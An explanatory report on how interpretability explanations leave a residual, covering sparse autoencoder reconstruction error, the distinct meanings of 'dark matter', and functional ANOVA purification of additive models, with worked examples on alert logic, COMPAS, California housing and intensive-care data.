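# Which interpretability claims hold when part of the model stays unexplained

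## What does it mean for an explanation to leave a residual?

Interpretability research studies how trained machine-learning models turn inputs into outputs, and tries to describe the process in terms that a person can follow. Most models of interest are too large for a complete description, so researchers explain a part. They may write a prediction as a sum of simple terms plus one term that they cannot simplify. Or they may rebuild a network's internal state from a list of recognisable ingredients and find that the copy is slightly off. Subtract the explained part from the whole, and what remains is the residual:

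$$\text{whole} = \text{explained part} + \text{residual}$$

This equation is true by construction, because the residual is defined as whatever is left after subtracting the explained part. Even an "explanation" equal to zero satisfies it, with the entire model as the residual. We therefore can't conclude anything about the model from the equation until we know something about the residual and have said what the explained part is supposed to show.

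For now, the field also has to work with explanations that leave a residual. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes the team's shift towards research that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

### Splitting a prediction

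Sums are widely used in interpretability. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) describes their use in both main branches of the field: methods that analyse a black-box model after training, and glass-box models, whose form lets a reader see how each prediction arises.

The standard glass-box model is the generalized additive model, or GAM. Its prediction from the input variables $x_1, x_2$ and so on is a plain sum:

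$$f(x) = c + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here $c$ is a constant and each $f_j$ is a curve that depends on one variable. The curves can take any shape, but the variables cannot interact. In a medical GAM, for example, ten more years of age shift the output by the same amount whatever the patient's blood pressure. *DNAMite* (2024), a paper on survival prediction, counts a model as glass-box if a collection of simple plots describes it completely. A GAM meets this definition because a reader with one plot per variable can work out any prediction by adding up the heights of the curves.

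Where variables do interact, this form costs accuracy. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)*, keep the curves and add one black-box term:

$$f(x) = \sum_j \pi_j(x_j) + \kappa(x)$$

Each $\pi_j$ is the contribution of one variable. The black-box term $\kappa$ takes all the variables at once and consists of too many small decision trees to read. In the paper's illustration, a model predicts that a person earns 150,000 dollars. A Ph.D. contributes 40,000, a computer science major 80,000 and a job in California 20,000, which makes 140,000. The black-box term adds the last 10,000 for interactions between these facts. Wang and colleagues train both parts together and penalise the black-box term so that it refines the prediction without dominating it. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) notes that the same function usually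 allows many such splits. Criteria such as functional ANOVA can single one out.

### Splitting an activation

The other main case lies inside a neural network. For each input, every layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, which one can treat as a vector in $d$-dimensional space. A transformer, the usual design for language models, keeps one such vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), and each layer adds its output to that vector instead of overwriting it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The name comes from network design and is unrelated to the residual of an explanation. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that what one layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer adds something that cancels it.

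Single numbers in such a vector often respond to several unrelated things. A widely held explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than the vector has dimensions, so their directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to pull them apart. It is a small second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write its general form as

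$$\text{hidden}(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc})$$

$$\text{Sae}(x) = W_{dec}\,\text{hidden}(x) + b_{dec}$$

The first line is the encoder. It shifts the activation $x$ by a learned constant, multiplies it by a learned matrix and applies a function $\sigma$ that leaves most entries at zero. In a TopK SAE, for example, $\sigma$ keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. The encoder's output is the sparse code, a list of $m$ latents, with $m$ much larger than $d$. The second line is the decoder. Each latent has a direction, which is a column of $W_{dec}$, and the decoder adds up the directions of the few active latents, each scaled by its latent's value. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, use four times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, with 64 active at a time.

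Training minimises the loss

$$\|x - \text{Sae}(x)\|^2 + S(\text{hidden}(x))$$

The first term grows as the copy gets worse. The second penalises codes with too many active latents, and is zero for a TopK SAE because $\sigma$ already enforces the limit. The loss doesn't measure what a latent means or how later layers use the activation. People assign the meanings afterwards by looking at the texts on which a latent is active.

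The copy is never perfect, and the difference is the reconstruction error:

$$\text{SaeError}(x) = x - \text{Sae}(x)$$

So $x = \text{Sae}(x) + \text{SaeError}(x)$, which has the same form as the income example. But Wang and colleagues build their split into the model, where $\kappa$ is a component that one can switch off. A language model has no built-in split, so the researcher imposes one afterwards with an SAE, and a different SAE splits $x$ differently.

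### How much is left over

The usual measure of an SAE's residual is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the residual's mean squared size divided by the total variance of the activations:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{E\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{E\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, $\bar{x}$ the mean activation and $E$ an average over inputs. Suppose the four activations are (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). Their mean is (0, 0), and each lies at a squared distance of 101 from it. If an SAE reconstructs the first number exactly and always returns 0 for the second, its squared error is 1 on each activation, and the FVU is 1/101, or about 0.01. The SAE therefore explains about 99% of the variance even though it loses the second number entirely.

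In several language models, a few extremely large values, known as massive activations, put nearly all the variance along one direction. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. The unexplained share outside that direction is about 890 times larger than the total figure suggests.

Researchers often call this leftover "dark matter". The image comes from a note by Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for July 2024, where it had a narrower meaning. The team had trained an SAE that resolved 13 million features, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood had a hundred or more such places, which would mean at least a hundred times more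 features than the SAE had found, most of them very rare. He compared dictionary learning, the family of methods to which SAEs belong, to a telescope that first shows the brightest stars and then fainter ones, and suggested that a large part of the sky might stay out of reach. A footnote links the analogy to dark matter in astronomy, which nobody can observe directly but which has visible effects.

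Later in 2024 Engels and colleagues used the term for unexplained variance in activations, whatever its source, and *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), a study of SAEs for clinical text, uses it the same way. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extends it to the mechanisms that its diagrams of a model's computation leave unobserved. In those diagrams the reconstruction error appears as "error nodes", which feed into other nodes but have no inputs. In 2026 Shi and colleagues listed three quantities that go by the name: unexplained activation variance, the share of paths through a diagram that pass through error nodes, and a count based on whether researchers find the explanation of a prompt satisfying. These quantities have different denominators and can't be converted into one another.

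Olah used "dark matter" for rare features that he guessed existed but that no SAE had yet extracted. Engels and colleagues use it for unexplained variance, which is what remains after subtracting the SAE's reconstruction from the model's activations and may or may not consist of such features. An SAE could also miss many rare features and still have a low FVU, because a feature that appears once in ten million tokens adds almost nothing to an average over tokens. From here on, this report uses "dark matter" as Engels and colleagues do.

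### Noise, prediction error and residual

Statisticians use "residual" for the gap between data and model, which is a different thing from the gap between a model and its explanation. The income example can hold all the relevant quantities at once. Suppose the person in fact earns 165,000 dollars, and people with the same degree, subject and state earn 158,000 on average. The 7,000 between these two figures is noise in the data, since no model with only those three facts could predict it. The model predicted 150,000, so its prediction error is 15,000: the noise, plus 8,000 of real pattern that it failed to learn. The readable terms add up to 140,000, so the explanation's residual is 10,000. In symbols, with $y$ for the true income, $f$ for the model and $g$ for its explained part:

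- noise: $y - E[y \mid x]$
- prediction error: $y - f(x)$
- residual of the explanation: $f(x) - g(x)$

The residual here is only $f(x) - g(x)$. It does not involve $y$, so it can be computed even for a made-up person. A very accurate model may leave a large residual, while a poor linear model leaves none. Once training is over, the model and the explanation are both fixed functions, so the same input always gives the same residual. Calling the residual "noise" implies that it does not matter for some purpose, which needs evidence.

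Prediction error and an explanation's residual are easy to confuse partly because one can turn into the other. *DNAMite* describes a way to fit an additive model in two stages. The first stage fits one-variable curves, and the second freezes them and fits two-variable terms to what the curves miss in the data. Whatever prediction error the new terms capture becomes part of the model, so it is now the explanation's residual for someone who looks only at the one-variable curves.

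### Two ways to carry signal

A residual can matter because it is informative, meaning that someone who sees it can predict something of interest, such as the topic of a text. It can also matter because it is causally active, meaning that the model behaves differently without it. Researchers test for causal activity by ablation, which means removing a component, running the model again and comparing the results. Delisle and Tan, for example, set one latent to zero (zero ablation) and record how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token. Others replace a component with its average value (mean ablation), and Shi and colleagues warn that scores from the two methods are not comparable. Researchers can ablate the whole reconstruction error by replacing $x$ with $\text{Sae}(x)$ and letting the model continue from there.

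Either kind of signal can occur without the other. In the four activations above, the residual is (0, 1) or (0, −1). If the second number records whether a text is in French, the residual predicts this perfectly, but if no later layer depends on that number, removing it changes nothing. Shi and colleagues recount a similar case from a study of networks that process chess transcripts, in which a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) scored 0.89 at detecting castling rights in a network with random weights. Castling rights correlate with the move number and with the syntax of the transcript, so a probe can detect them even in an untrained network, which has not learned to use them.

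The reverse case would be a component with the same large value on every input. It predicts nothing, because it never varies, but later layers may depend on it, in which case setting it to zero would disrupt them. (Mean ablation would have no effect, because it would put the same value back.) Massive activations are close to this case. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work which found that these values can be mostly independent of the input, and that removing individual weights that generate them can severely degrade a language model. SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost exactly, so it makes up little of their error, but any component that an explanation drops could matter to later layers even if it predicts nothing.

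A component's share of the variance is also a poor guide to its causal importance. Shi and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment that split concept vectors into a small component, with a median of 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. When the experimenters swapped in another concept's small component, that concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. The models are proprietary and Shi and colleagues found no replication, so the rates may not carry over to other models.

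### What people conclude from the explained part

Whether signal in the residual undermines a conclusion depends on the kind of conclusion. Six kinds are common, and researchers do not always say which one they mean.

| Claim | What it asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Some information can be read from the explained part | "The SAE's latents reveal whether a text mentions San Francisco." |
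| Effect | Changing a named part changes behaviour in a stated way | "Raising the San Francisco latent makes the model bring up the city more often." |
| Contribution | A named part accounts for a stated amount or share of the output | "The Ph.D. adds 40,000 dollars to the predicted income." |
| Sufficiency | The explained part alone reproduces the behaviour | "The model answers questions about the city just as well from the SAE's reconstruction." |
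| Absence | Nothing else relevant is at work in the model | "Nothing besides these five latents influences the answer." |
| Identity | The parts named are the units the model itself uses | "The San Francisco latent is one of the variables with which the network computes." |

Shi and colleagues' six-level scale for claims about features partly overlaps with this list. Its two lowest levels, that an activation encodes a feature and that a given kind of decoder can recover it, are both presence claims. Its "functional substitution" is sufficiency, and its "causal deployment" is effect. Another level, recovering the true feature directions, is close to identity, and the top level is for accounts that predict the results of experiments they were not fitted to. Contribution and absence have no level of their own. The scale grades evidence only about features that someone has named, while an absence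 claim covers everything else.

Sufficiency and identity are the easiest pair to confuse. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues rewrite a model's computation in terms of interpretable features and add back the reconstruction error, so that every activation and output matches the original exactly. They note that the two versions may still use different mechanisms. An identity claim is a claim that the mechanisms are the same, and people make such claims about quite different units. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a working hypothesis published as an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that "a network's own mechanisms are its legible building blocks" and that researchers can study neurons directly, without first training an SAE to untangle them. If that is right, an SAE's latents would be the wrong units even if it reconstructed every activation perfectly.

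## Why can one model have contradictory explanations, and how does purification choose among them?

A contribution claim such as "the Ph.D. adds 40,000 dollars" has a definite meaning only if there is one way to divide the model's output into terms, and usually there are many. An analyst can move an effect from one term to another without changing any prediction, and a reader of the individual terms will then draw a different conclusion about the same model. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, demonstrate the problem on functions of two yes-or-no inputs and give an algorithm that selects one version.

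### Three accounts of the same alert

Take a hospital alert that goes off only if a patient has both a fever ($x_1 = 1$) and a fast pulse ($x_2 = 1$). Its output is the logical AND of the two inputs: 1 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise. One can write this output as a sum of two main effects, which depend on one input each, and an interaction, which depends on both. Here are three ways to do so:

| Form | Fever | Fast pulse | Interaction |
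|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | +1 if the patient has both |
| OR | +1 | +1 | −1 if the patient has at least one |
| XOR ("exclusive or") | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 if the patient has exactly one |

All three forms produce the same alerts. For a patient with a fever and a normal pulse, the OR form gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and the XOR form gives 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0. But a doctor who reads the AND form would conclude that fever does nothing by itself and that the two signs reinforce each other. The same doctor reading the OR form would conclude that fever adds a full point by itself and that the two signs partly cancel. The split is not identifiable, even with more data, because the forms agree on every possible patient.

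Continuous inputs have the same problem. Lengerich and colleagues describe a whole family of ways to rewrite a linear model with a product term, and three members of that family are

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2 \;=\; -1 + (x_1+1)(x_2+1) \;=\; -x_1 + x_2 + x_1(x_2+2)$$

The separate effect of $x_1$ looks positive in the first expression, absent in the second and negative in the third.

These ambiguities can mislead researchers as well as individual readers. Lengerich and colleagues revisit a 2016 study by Wright, Ziegler and König, which tested whether random forests (averages of many decision trees) can learn interactions between genetic variants. The study generated data from five formulas, including one labelled "interaction only" and another labelled "redundant". In the notation above, these two are AND and OR. When both are rewritten in a common form, they have equal main effects and interactions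 of equal size, so the "interaction only" data contained substantial main effects. The original results suggested that forests are poor at learning interactions. Lengerich and colleagues interpret them more favourably, as showing that among interactions of equal strength, the forests preferentially found those whose variables also had strong main effects.

### The functional ANOVA conditions

Functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) picks one form by requiring that no term contain an effect that fewer variables could express. For two inputs, the split is

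$$f(x_1,x_2) = f_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + f_{12}(x_1,x_2)$$

and the conditions are

$$E[f_1]=E[f_2]=0,\qquad E[f_{12}\mid x_1]=0,\qquad E[f_{12}\mid x_2]=0$$

where the last two have to hold for every value of $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the interaction averaged +0.3 among patients with a fever, for example, that 0.3 would be an effect of fever, and the conditions would force it into $f_1$. The averages run over a distribution of inputs, which the analyst has to choose.

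With more inputs there is one term $f_u$ for every set $u$ of variables, and the condition becomes

$$E[f_u(x_u)\mid x_v]=0\quad\text{for every smaller set } v \subset u$$

Equivalently, $f_u$ is orthogonal to every function of the variables in $v$, meaning that their product averages to zero. Statisticians call this hierarchical orthogonality because it relates a term only to terms on subsets of its variables. For example, $f_{12}$ must be orthogonal to $f_1$ and $f_2$, but $f_1$ need not be orthogonal to $f_2$, nor $f_{12}$ to $f_3$.

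Wassily Hoeffding introduced the decomposition in 1948 for independent inputs, where each term has an explicit formula. The term $f_1$ is $E[f\mid x_1]-E[f]$, and terms that involve more variables are found by adding and subtracting such averages. Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, credits Stone (1994) and Hooker (2007) with extending the decomposition to dependent inputs. It is still unique in that case, but Hoeffding's formula no longer gives it.

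With two inputs, only one split satisfies the conditions. If two splits of the same function both satisfied them, the differences between their terms, $D_0$, $D_1(x_1)$, $D_2(x_2)$ and $D_{12}(x_1,x_2)$, would add up to zero. Then $D_{12}$ would equal $-(D_0+D_1+D_2)$, a sum of functions of at most one variable. But $D_{12}$ is orthogonal to all such functions, so it is orthogonal to itself and must be zero. That leaves $D_1(x_1) = -D_0 - D_2(x_2)$. If the two inputs can vary separately, a function of $x_1$ can equal a function of $x_2$ only when both are constant. Since $D_1$ and $D_2$ average to zero, they must both be zero, and so must $D_0$.

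The last step breaks down if one input determines the other. Suppose a model takes the patient's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Any curve in one can move to the other without changing a prediction on real patients, and both versions satisfy the conditions. Uniqueness therefore requires a non-degeneracy condition, and authors differ on how much they ask for:

- Bénard states the theorem for inputs between 0 and 1 whose joint density lies between two positive constants.
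- Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, divide the inputs into two groups in every possible way, and require the joint density to be at least some fixed positive fraction of the product of the groups' own densities. For yes-or-no inputs, this means that every combination must have some probability.
- Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, rule out exact functional relationships between groups of inputs, and also statistical dependence that comes arbitrarily close to one.

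Il Idrissi and colleagues add that hierarchical orthogonality is itself a choice. Other conditions would give a different split that is also unique. So the theorem establishes that two people who accept the same conditions and the same input distribution will get the same terms, but not that a model "really" consists of its functional ANOVA terms.

### Purification on the AND table

Purification starts from any split and moves effects from higher-order terms to lower-order ones until the conditions hold. Lengerich and colleagues' mass-moving algorithm does this for functions that are constant within cells, such as sums of decision trees, because each term of such a function can be stored as a table of numbers. The algorithm subtracts the average of a row or column of an interaction table from every entry in that row or column, then adds it to the matching entry of a main effect. Predictions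 stay the same because the two changes cancel.

For the alert, start with the AND form and give all four combinations of inputs equal weight. The rows of the table stand for $x_1 = 0$ and $x_1 = 1$, and the columns for $x_2 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0.25&-0.25\\-0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

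1. The row averages are 0 and 0.5. Subtract them from the rows and add them to the main effect of $x_1$, which becomes (0, 0.5).
2. The column averages of the new table are −0.25 and 0.25. Subtract them from the columns and add them to the main effect of $x_2$, which becomes (−0.25, 0.25).
3. Check the rows again. Their averages are now zero, so the interaction is pure.
4. Center the main effects. The main effect of $x_1$ averages 0.25, which moves to the intercept and leaves (−0.25, 0.25). The main effect of $x_2$ already averages zero.

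The result is an intercept of 0.25, main effects of ±0.25, and an interaction of +0.25 when the inputs agree and −0.25 when they differ. For a patient with both signs, each of the four terms is 0.25, so the score is 1. The OR form and the XOR form both purify to the same four terms, so purification answers the doctor's question, at least for equal weights. Fever has an effect of its own, and the interaction adds to the score when the two signs are both present or both absent.

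A different alert that goes off if the patient has at least one of the signs purifies to an intercept of 0.75 and the same main effects. Its interaction is −0.25 when the inputs agree and +0.25 when they differ. By Lengerich and colleagues' own formulas, the interactions of AND and OR have the same size and opposite signs, although they describe the two as identical. Both are multiples of a centered XOR, as is every pure interaction between two binary inputs with equal weights.

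In models with larger interactions, the algorithm starts with the terms that involve the most variables and works down from triples to pairs, then to main effects and finally to the intercept. One pass over the rows and columns is enough if the weights within each row are equal or, more generally, if the inputs are independent. With dependent inputs, subtracting the column averages can make the row averages nonzero again, so the algorithm has to repeat both steps until all the averages are zero.

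Lengerich and colleagues also state that the unpurified amount at least halves in every round, whatever the weights. This overstates the speed when the inputs are strongly correlated. If the two cells where the inputs agree each have weight 0.49 and the other two each have weight 0.01, every round of row or column averages removes only 4% of what remains. The algorithm still converges, but needs many more rounds than the theorem implies. In the paper's own simulations, with randomly drawn tables and weights, almost all of the movement happened in the first round.

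Purification also depends on the scale of the output. The product $x_1x_2$ contains an interaction, but its logarithm, $\log x_1 + \log x_2$, does not. When Lengerich and colleagues mixed the two formulas in varying proportions, the purified interaction was zero for the pure logarithm and grew steadily as the product's share increased. Someone who reports that two variables interact therefore needs to state the scale, for example whether a risk model outputs a probability or log odds.

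### The same model with different inputs

Equal weights made the arithmetic easy, but fever and a fast pulse tend to occur together. Suppose that 40% of patients have both, 40% have neither, and 10% have each sign alone. The alert follows the same rule as before. Purification now gives different terms:

| | Equal weights | Weights 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Main effects | ±0.25 | ±0.25 |
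| Interaction when the inputs agree | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Interaction when the inputs differ | −0.25 | −0.40 |
| Variance of the output | 0.1875 | 0.24 |
| Variance of the interaction | 0.0625 | 0.04 |
| Interaction's share of the variance | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The interaction's share falls by half because correlated signs make the alert easier to predict from either sign alone. The model is the same, but the averages are taken over a different population.

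The main effects stay the same in this example, but they can also change sign. For the earlier function $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ with independent inputs, the purified main effect of $x_1$ has slope $1+E[x_2]$, because the function's average over $x_2$ rises by that amount for each unit of $x_1$. The slope is 1 if $x_2$ averages 0, 0 if it averages −1, and −1 if it averages −2. These are the slopes in the three expressions that seemed to contradict each other earlier. Each gives the correct effect of $x_1$ for some population and is misleading for the others, so purification resolves the contradiction only because the analyst has specified the population.

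Lengerich and colleagues argue that the right weights are the true distribution of the data, which they say is seldom known. They try three substitutes: equal weights, the frequencies in the training data, and a mixture of the two. The right population also depends on the question. When a hospital adopts another hospital's model, its patients are different, so a contribution claim that was correct at the original hospital may be wrong at the new one.

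#### Shares of the variance

Functional ANOVA is named for the way it divides up variance. Agrawal and Broderick (2021) explain in *The SKIM-FA Kernel* that the variances of the terms add up to the variance of the whole function if the inputs are independent. For the alert with equal weights, the two main effects and the interaction each account for a third of the variance. If the inputs are dependent, the terms are still unique, but their shares of the variance are no longer uniquely defined.

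In the correlated example, each main effect has a variance of 0.0625 and the interaction has 0.04, for a sum of 0.165. The remaining 0.075 of the total 0.24 comes from the covariance between the two main effects, and the function doesn't determine which of them it belongs to. Fever accounts for two thirds of the variance if we consider it first, since it also predicts much of what the pulse contributes, but it adds only one sixth if we consider it after the pulse.

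Chastaing and colleagues split the covariance evenly, which gives fever 5/12. Il Idrissi and colleagues propose two other accounts. One reports a variable's own variance separately from its covariance with other terms. The other distinguishes interaction from dependence by recomputing the shares as if the inputs were independent. The alert's interaction share is then one third again, instead of one sixth. A statement such as "fever explains 40% of the alert's variance" therefore needs a rule for shared variance as well as a population. Il Idrissi and colleagues prove that the terms are all mutually orthogonal only when the inputs are independent, so any dependence between inputs creates this problem.

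### Prisons, houses and intensive care

In real models, the effect of purification depends on how much main effect has ended up in the interactions, which depends on the training method. Lengerich and colleagues compare two kinds of tree-based models with pairwise interactions on three datasets. In one, which they call XGB2, each small tree may split on two variables, and training does not prioritize main effects. The other, GA2M, fits the main effects first and then the interactions, much like the two-stage procedure in *DNAMite*.

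COMPAS is a commercial system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending and informs bail decisions in the United States. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica released scores and outcomes for defendants in Broward County, Florida. Lengerich and colleagues trained some additive models to imitate the scores and others to predict actual reoffending. Purification changed the main effects considerably and brought those of XGB2 much closer to those of the other models. Many main effects in a simpler boosted model, whose trees split only once, had the opposite sign from those in the other models. That simpler model has no interactions, so the reversals can't come from main effects hidden inside interaction terms, which shows that the learning algorithm matters too. The strength of the main effects also varied with the distribution used for purification. The paper is inconsistent about whether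 their signs varied, with one sentence reporting occasional changes and another reporting none. An auditor who wants to know whether COMPAS penalises a particular attribute would have to recompute the effects to find out whether the sign depends on the distribution.

The California housing dataset, from the 1990 census, gives the median house price in each district. Before purification, the interaction between latitude and longitude in XGB2 placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this anomaly, which Lengerich and colleagues trace to the influence of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas. This is plausible, because a point with the latitude of Los Angeles and the longitude of San Francisco lies in the sea. Purification moved the high values out of the interaction and into the separate effects of latitude and longitude, but the model's prediction for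 such a point stayed the same. The model may still predict prices that are too high in the ocean, and the purified interaction plot no longer shows this.

The third dataset, MIMIC-III, contains records of intensive-care patients, and the models predict death during the hospital stay. The curve for age barely changed in GA2M under any distribution, but in XGB2 it changed noticeably and depended on the distribution. Blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, takes part in many interactions, and its curve changed substantially even in GA2M. For values near 50, different distributions led to different interpretations of the risk. Fitting main effects first therefore reduces how much of them ends up in the interactions but does not eliminate the problem.

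The purified curves were sometimes rougher than the originals. Purification does not change the model, so the roughness must have already been in the interactions, where a reader of the main effects would not have seen it. Lengerich and colleagues take this as a sign that tree-based models estimate interactions noisily, and suggest that smoothing the interactions could improve accuracy.

These studies compare explanations of the same fitted models, so they are good evidence that unpurified terms can mislead. They are weaker evidence about how often this happens, because the paper covers three datasets and shows selected curves, and its most striking examples come from XGB2, which was not designed to have readable main effects.

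### Models that satisfy the conditions by design

Purification repairs an already trained model. Four papers from a group at Seoul National University instead make identifiability part of the method, three during training and one immediately after.

*Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces ANOVA-TPNN, a neural network built from small S-shaped curves. Each curve has one value on the left and another on the right, and the network sets the right-hand value so that the curve averages to zero over its variable. Interactions are products of these curves. Because each factor averages to zero over its own variable, the product averages to zero over each of its variables. Training can therefore adjust the steepness and position of every curve without violating this condition.

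The condition should make the terms more stable when the same kind of model is trained repeatedly, because networks without it can arrive at a different split each time. Park and colleagues measured how much the terms changed between runs on nine datasets, comparing ANOVA-TPNN with two networks without the condition, the Neural Additive Model (NAM) and the Neural Basis Model (NBM). ANOVA-TPNN's terms were the most stable on all nine datasets with pairwise interactions, and on eight with main effects only. On the California housing data with interactions, for example, its instability score was 0.035, compared with 0.071 for NAM and 0.075 for NBM.

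Another experiment used data generated from three known formulas to test whether the estimated size of each term reveals which terms are in the formula. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ANOVA-TPNN scored between 0.94 and 1, while NAM scored between 0.31 and 0.38 and NBM between 0.48 and 0.52. Using the sizes of NAM's terms to decide which interactions exist would have been worse than guessing, even though those terms add up to a usable prediction.

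ANOVA-TPNN needs a list of candidate terms in advance, and the number of candidates grows quickly. With 700 inputs there are about 245,000 pairs alone. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same building blocks but uses a random search to choose which variables each block combines, so the model can include interactions of three or more variables without listing them all. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (Park, Kong and Kim, 2025) does the same with decision trees and calls the method ANOVA-BART. A tree on one variable takes a value $\beta$ below its split point and a value of the opposite sign above it, scaled by the number of data points on each side so that the average is zero. For a split at the median the two values are $\beta$ and $-\beta$, and the product of two such trees is the XOR table from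 the alert.

Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *SCAN*, return to the approach of imposing the conditions afterwards. Their network learns which variables to combine, and a separate step then computes the functional ANOVA terms by adding and subtracting averages, as in Hoeffding's formula. They work through $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$ with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1. The result is

$$\tfrac54 + \tfrac32\left(x_1-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac32\left(x_2-\tfrac12\right)+\left(x_1-\tfrac12\right)\left(x_2-\tfrac12\right)$$

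and the calculation gives the same terms if one starts from $-x_1+x_2+x_1(x_2+2)$. For models with up to 100 inputs this step takes a few seconds. Its cost still grows exponentially with the number of variables in the largest interaction.

Identifiable terms can be used to check other explanations, such as those from SHAP, a popular method that gives each input a single score for a given prediction. Under the conditions that ANOVA-TPNN imposes, an input's SHAP value is its main effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. With equal weights, fever gets 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375 for a patient with both signs. Only the separate terms show that 0.125 of this score comes from the interaction.

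All four methods simplify the input distribution in the same way. They require each term to average to zero over one variable at a time, using that variable's own distribution and ignoring how it depends on the others. In effect they purify for a population in which someone has shuffled every column of the data independently:

| Method | When it imposes the conditions | Input distribution |
|---|---|---|
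| Mass-moving | After training | Whatever weights the analyst supplies |
| ANOVA-TPNN | During training | Each variable separately, observed or uniform |
| Bayesian version of ANOVA-TPNN | During training | Each variable separately, as observed |
| ANOVA-BART | During training | Each variable separately, as observed |
| SCAN | After training | Each variable separately, as observed |
| TreeHFD | After training | Joint distribution, approximated from a sample |

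When the inputs are independent, the simplification doesn't change the terms. For the correlated patients above, who have each sign half of the time, these methods would return the equal-weight terms, with an interaction of ±0.25. That interaction averages 0.15 among the actual patients, so it still contains part of the intercept. If the two signs were correlated and also differed from 50% in frequency, it would generally contain part of the main effects as well. Shuffling also creates combinations that never occur, such as districts in the Pacific, so the terms depend partly on the model's outputs for them. But the averages are easy to compute, and the decomposition is unique for the shuffled population because shuffling makes the inputs independent.

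TreeHFD, Bénard's algorithm, avoids mass-moving for sums of decision trees. Mass-moving requires the joint distribution as an input, which is very difficult to estimate with more than a few variables. TreeHFD instead divides the input space along each tree's split points and requires the averages to be zero only over the resulting cells. It can estimate these averages from the data and find the terms by least squares. The terms satisfy hierarchical orthogonality exactly within a single tree and approximately when summed over many trees. The approximation is good when the density varies little within each cell. The general problem remains hard, and *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), which relies on TreeHFD, still lists the practical computation of the decomposition as open.

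### When the explanation leaves terms out

A complete functional ANOVA of a model with 20 inputs has more than a million terms, too many to read, so published explanations usually keep the main effects and perhaps some pairs. The remaining terms become the residual. Purification restricts what this residual can contain. A dropped interaction between age and blood pressure can't include a curve in either input alone, because purification has already moved those curves into the main effects. Without purification, a dropped interaction could include them. In the AND form of the alert, dropping the interaction would remove everything the model does.

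When the inputs are independent, all terms are orthogonal to one another, so the dropped terms contain nothing that the kept terms could have expressed. The kept main effects are also the sum of one-variable curves that best approximates the model in squared error.

This stronger guarantee can fail when inputs are dependent, because hierarchical orthogonality allows $f_{12}$ to correlate with functions of a third variable. Suppose a model computes the XOR of $x_1$ and $x_2$, two independent inputs that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. A third input, $x_3$, matches this XOR 90% of the time, but the model doesn't use it. The functional ANOVA then consists of a constant and a pure interaction $f_{12}$, with no main effects, even though a curve in $x_3$ alone could reproduce 64% of the variance. Including that curve in the explanation would help someone who wants to predict the model's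 output from one variable at a time, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which inputs the model uses.

Purification also doesn't ensure that the omitted terms are small. In the XOR model, an explanation by main effects is a constant, so the residual contains all of the variation. In the alert example, it contains a third or a sixth, depending on the patients. The importance of larger interactions varies across benchmarks too. On the California housing data, SCAN, which can use interactions of any size, had an average error of 0.471, and the best model limited to pairs had 0.473, so larger interactions seem to matter little there. On Madelon, an artificial dataset with known higher-order interactions among a few of its 500 inputs, SCAN scored 0.895 (on a scale where 0.5 is guessing), and the best model limited to pairs scored 0.818. Not all of that gap comes from the larger interactions,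 since SCAN without its refinements for selecting variables scored only 0.656. For a particular fitted model, one can measure the omitted part directly as the variance of the residual on a sample of inputs.

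## What can be read off a glass-box model once a black-box residual is added?

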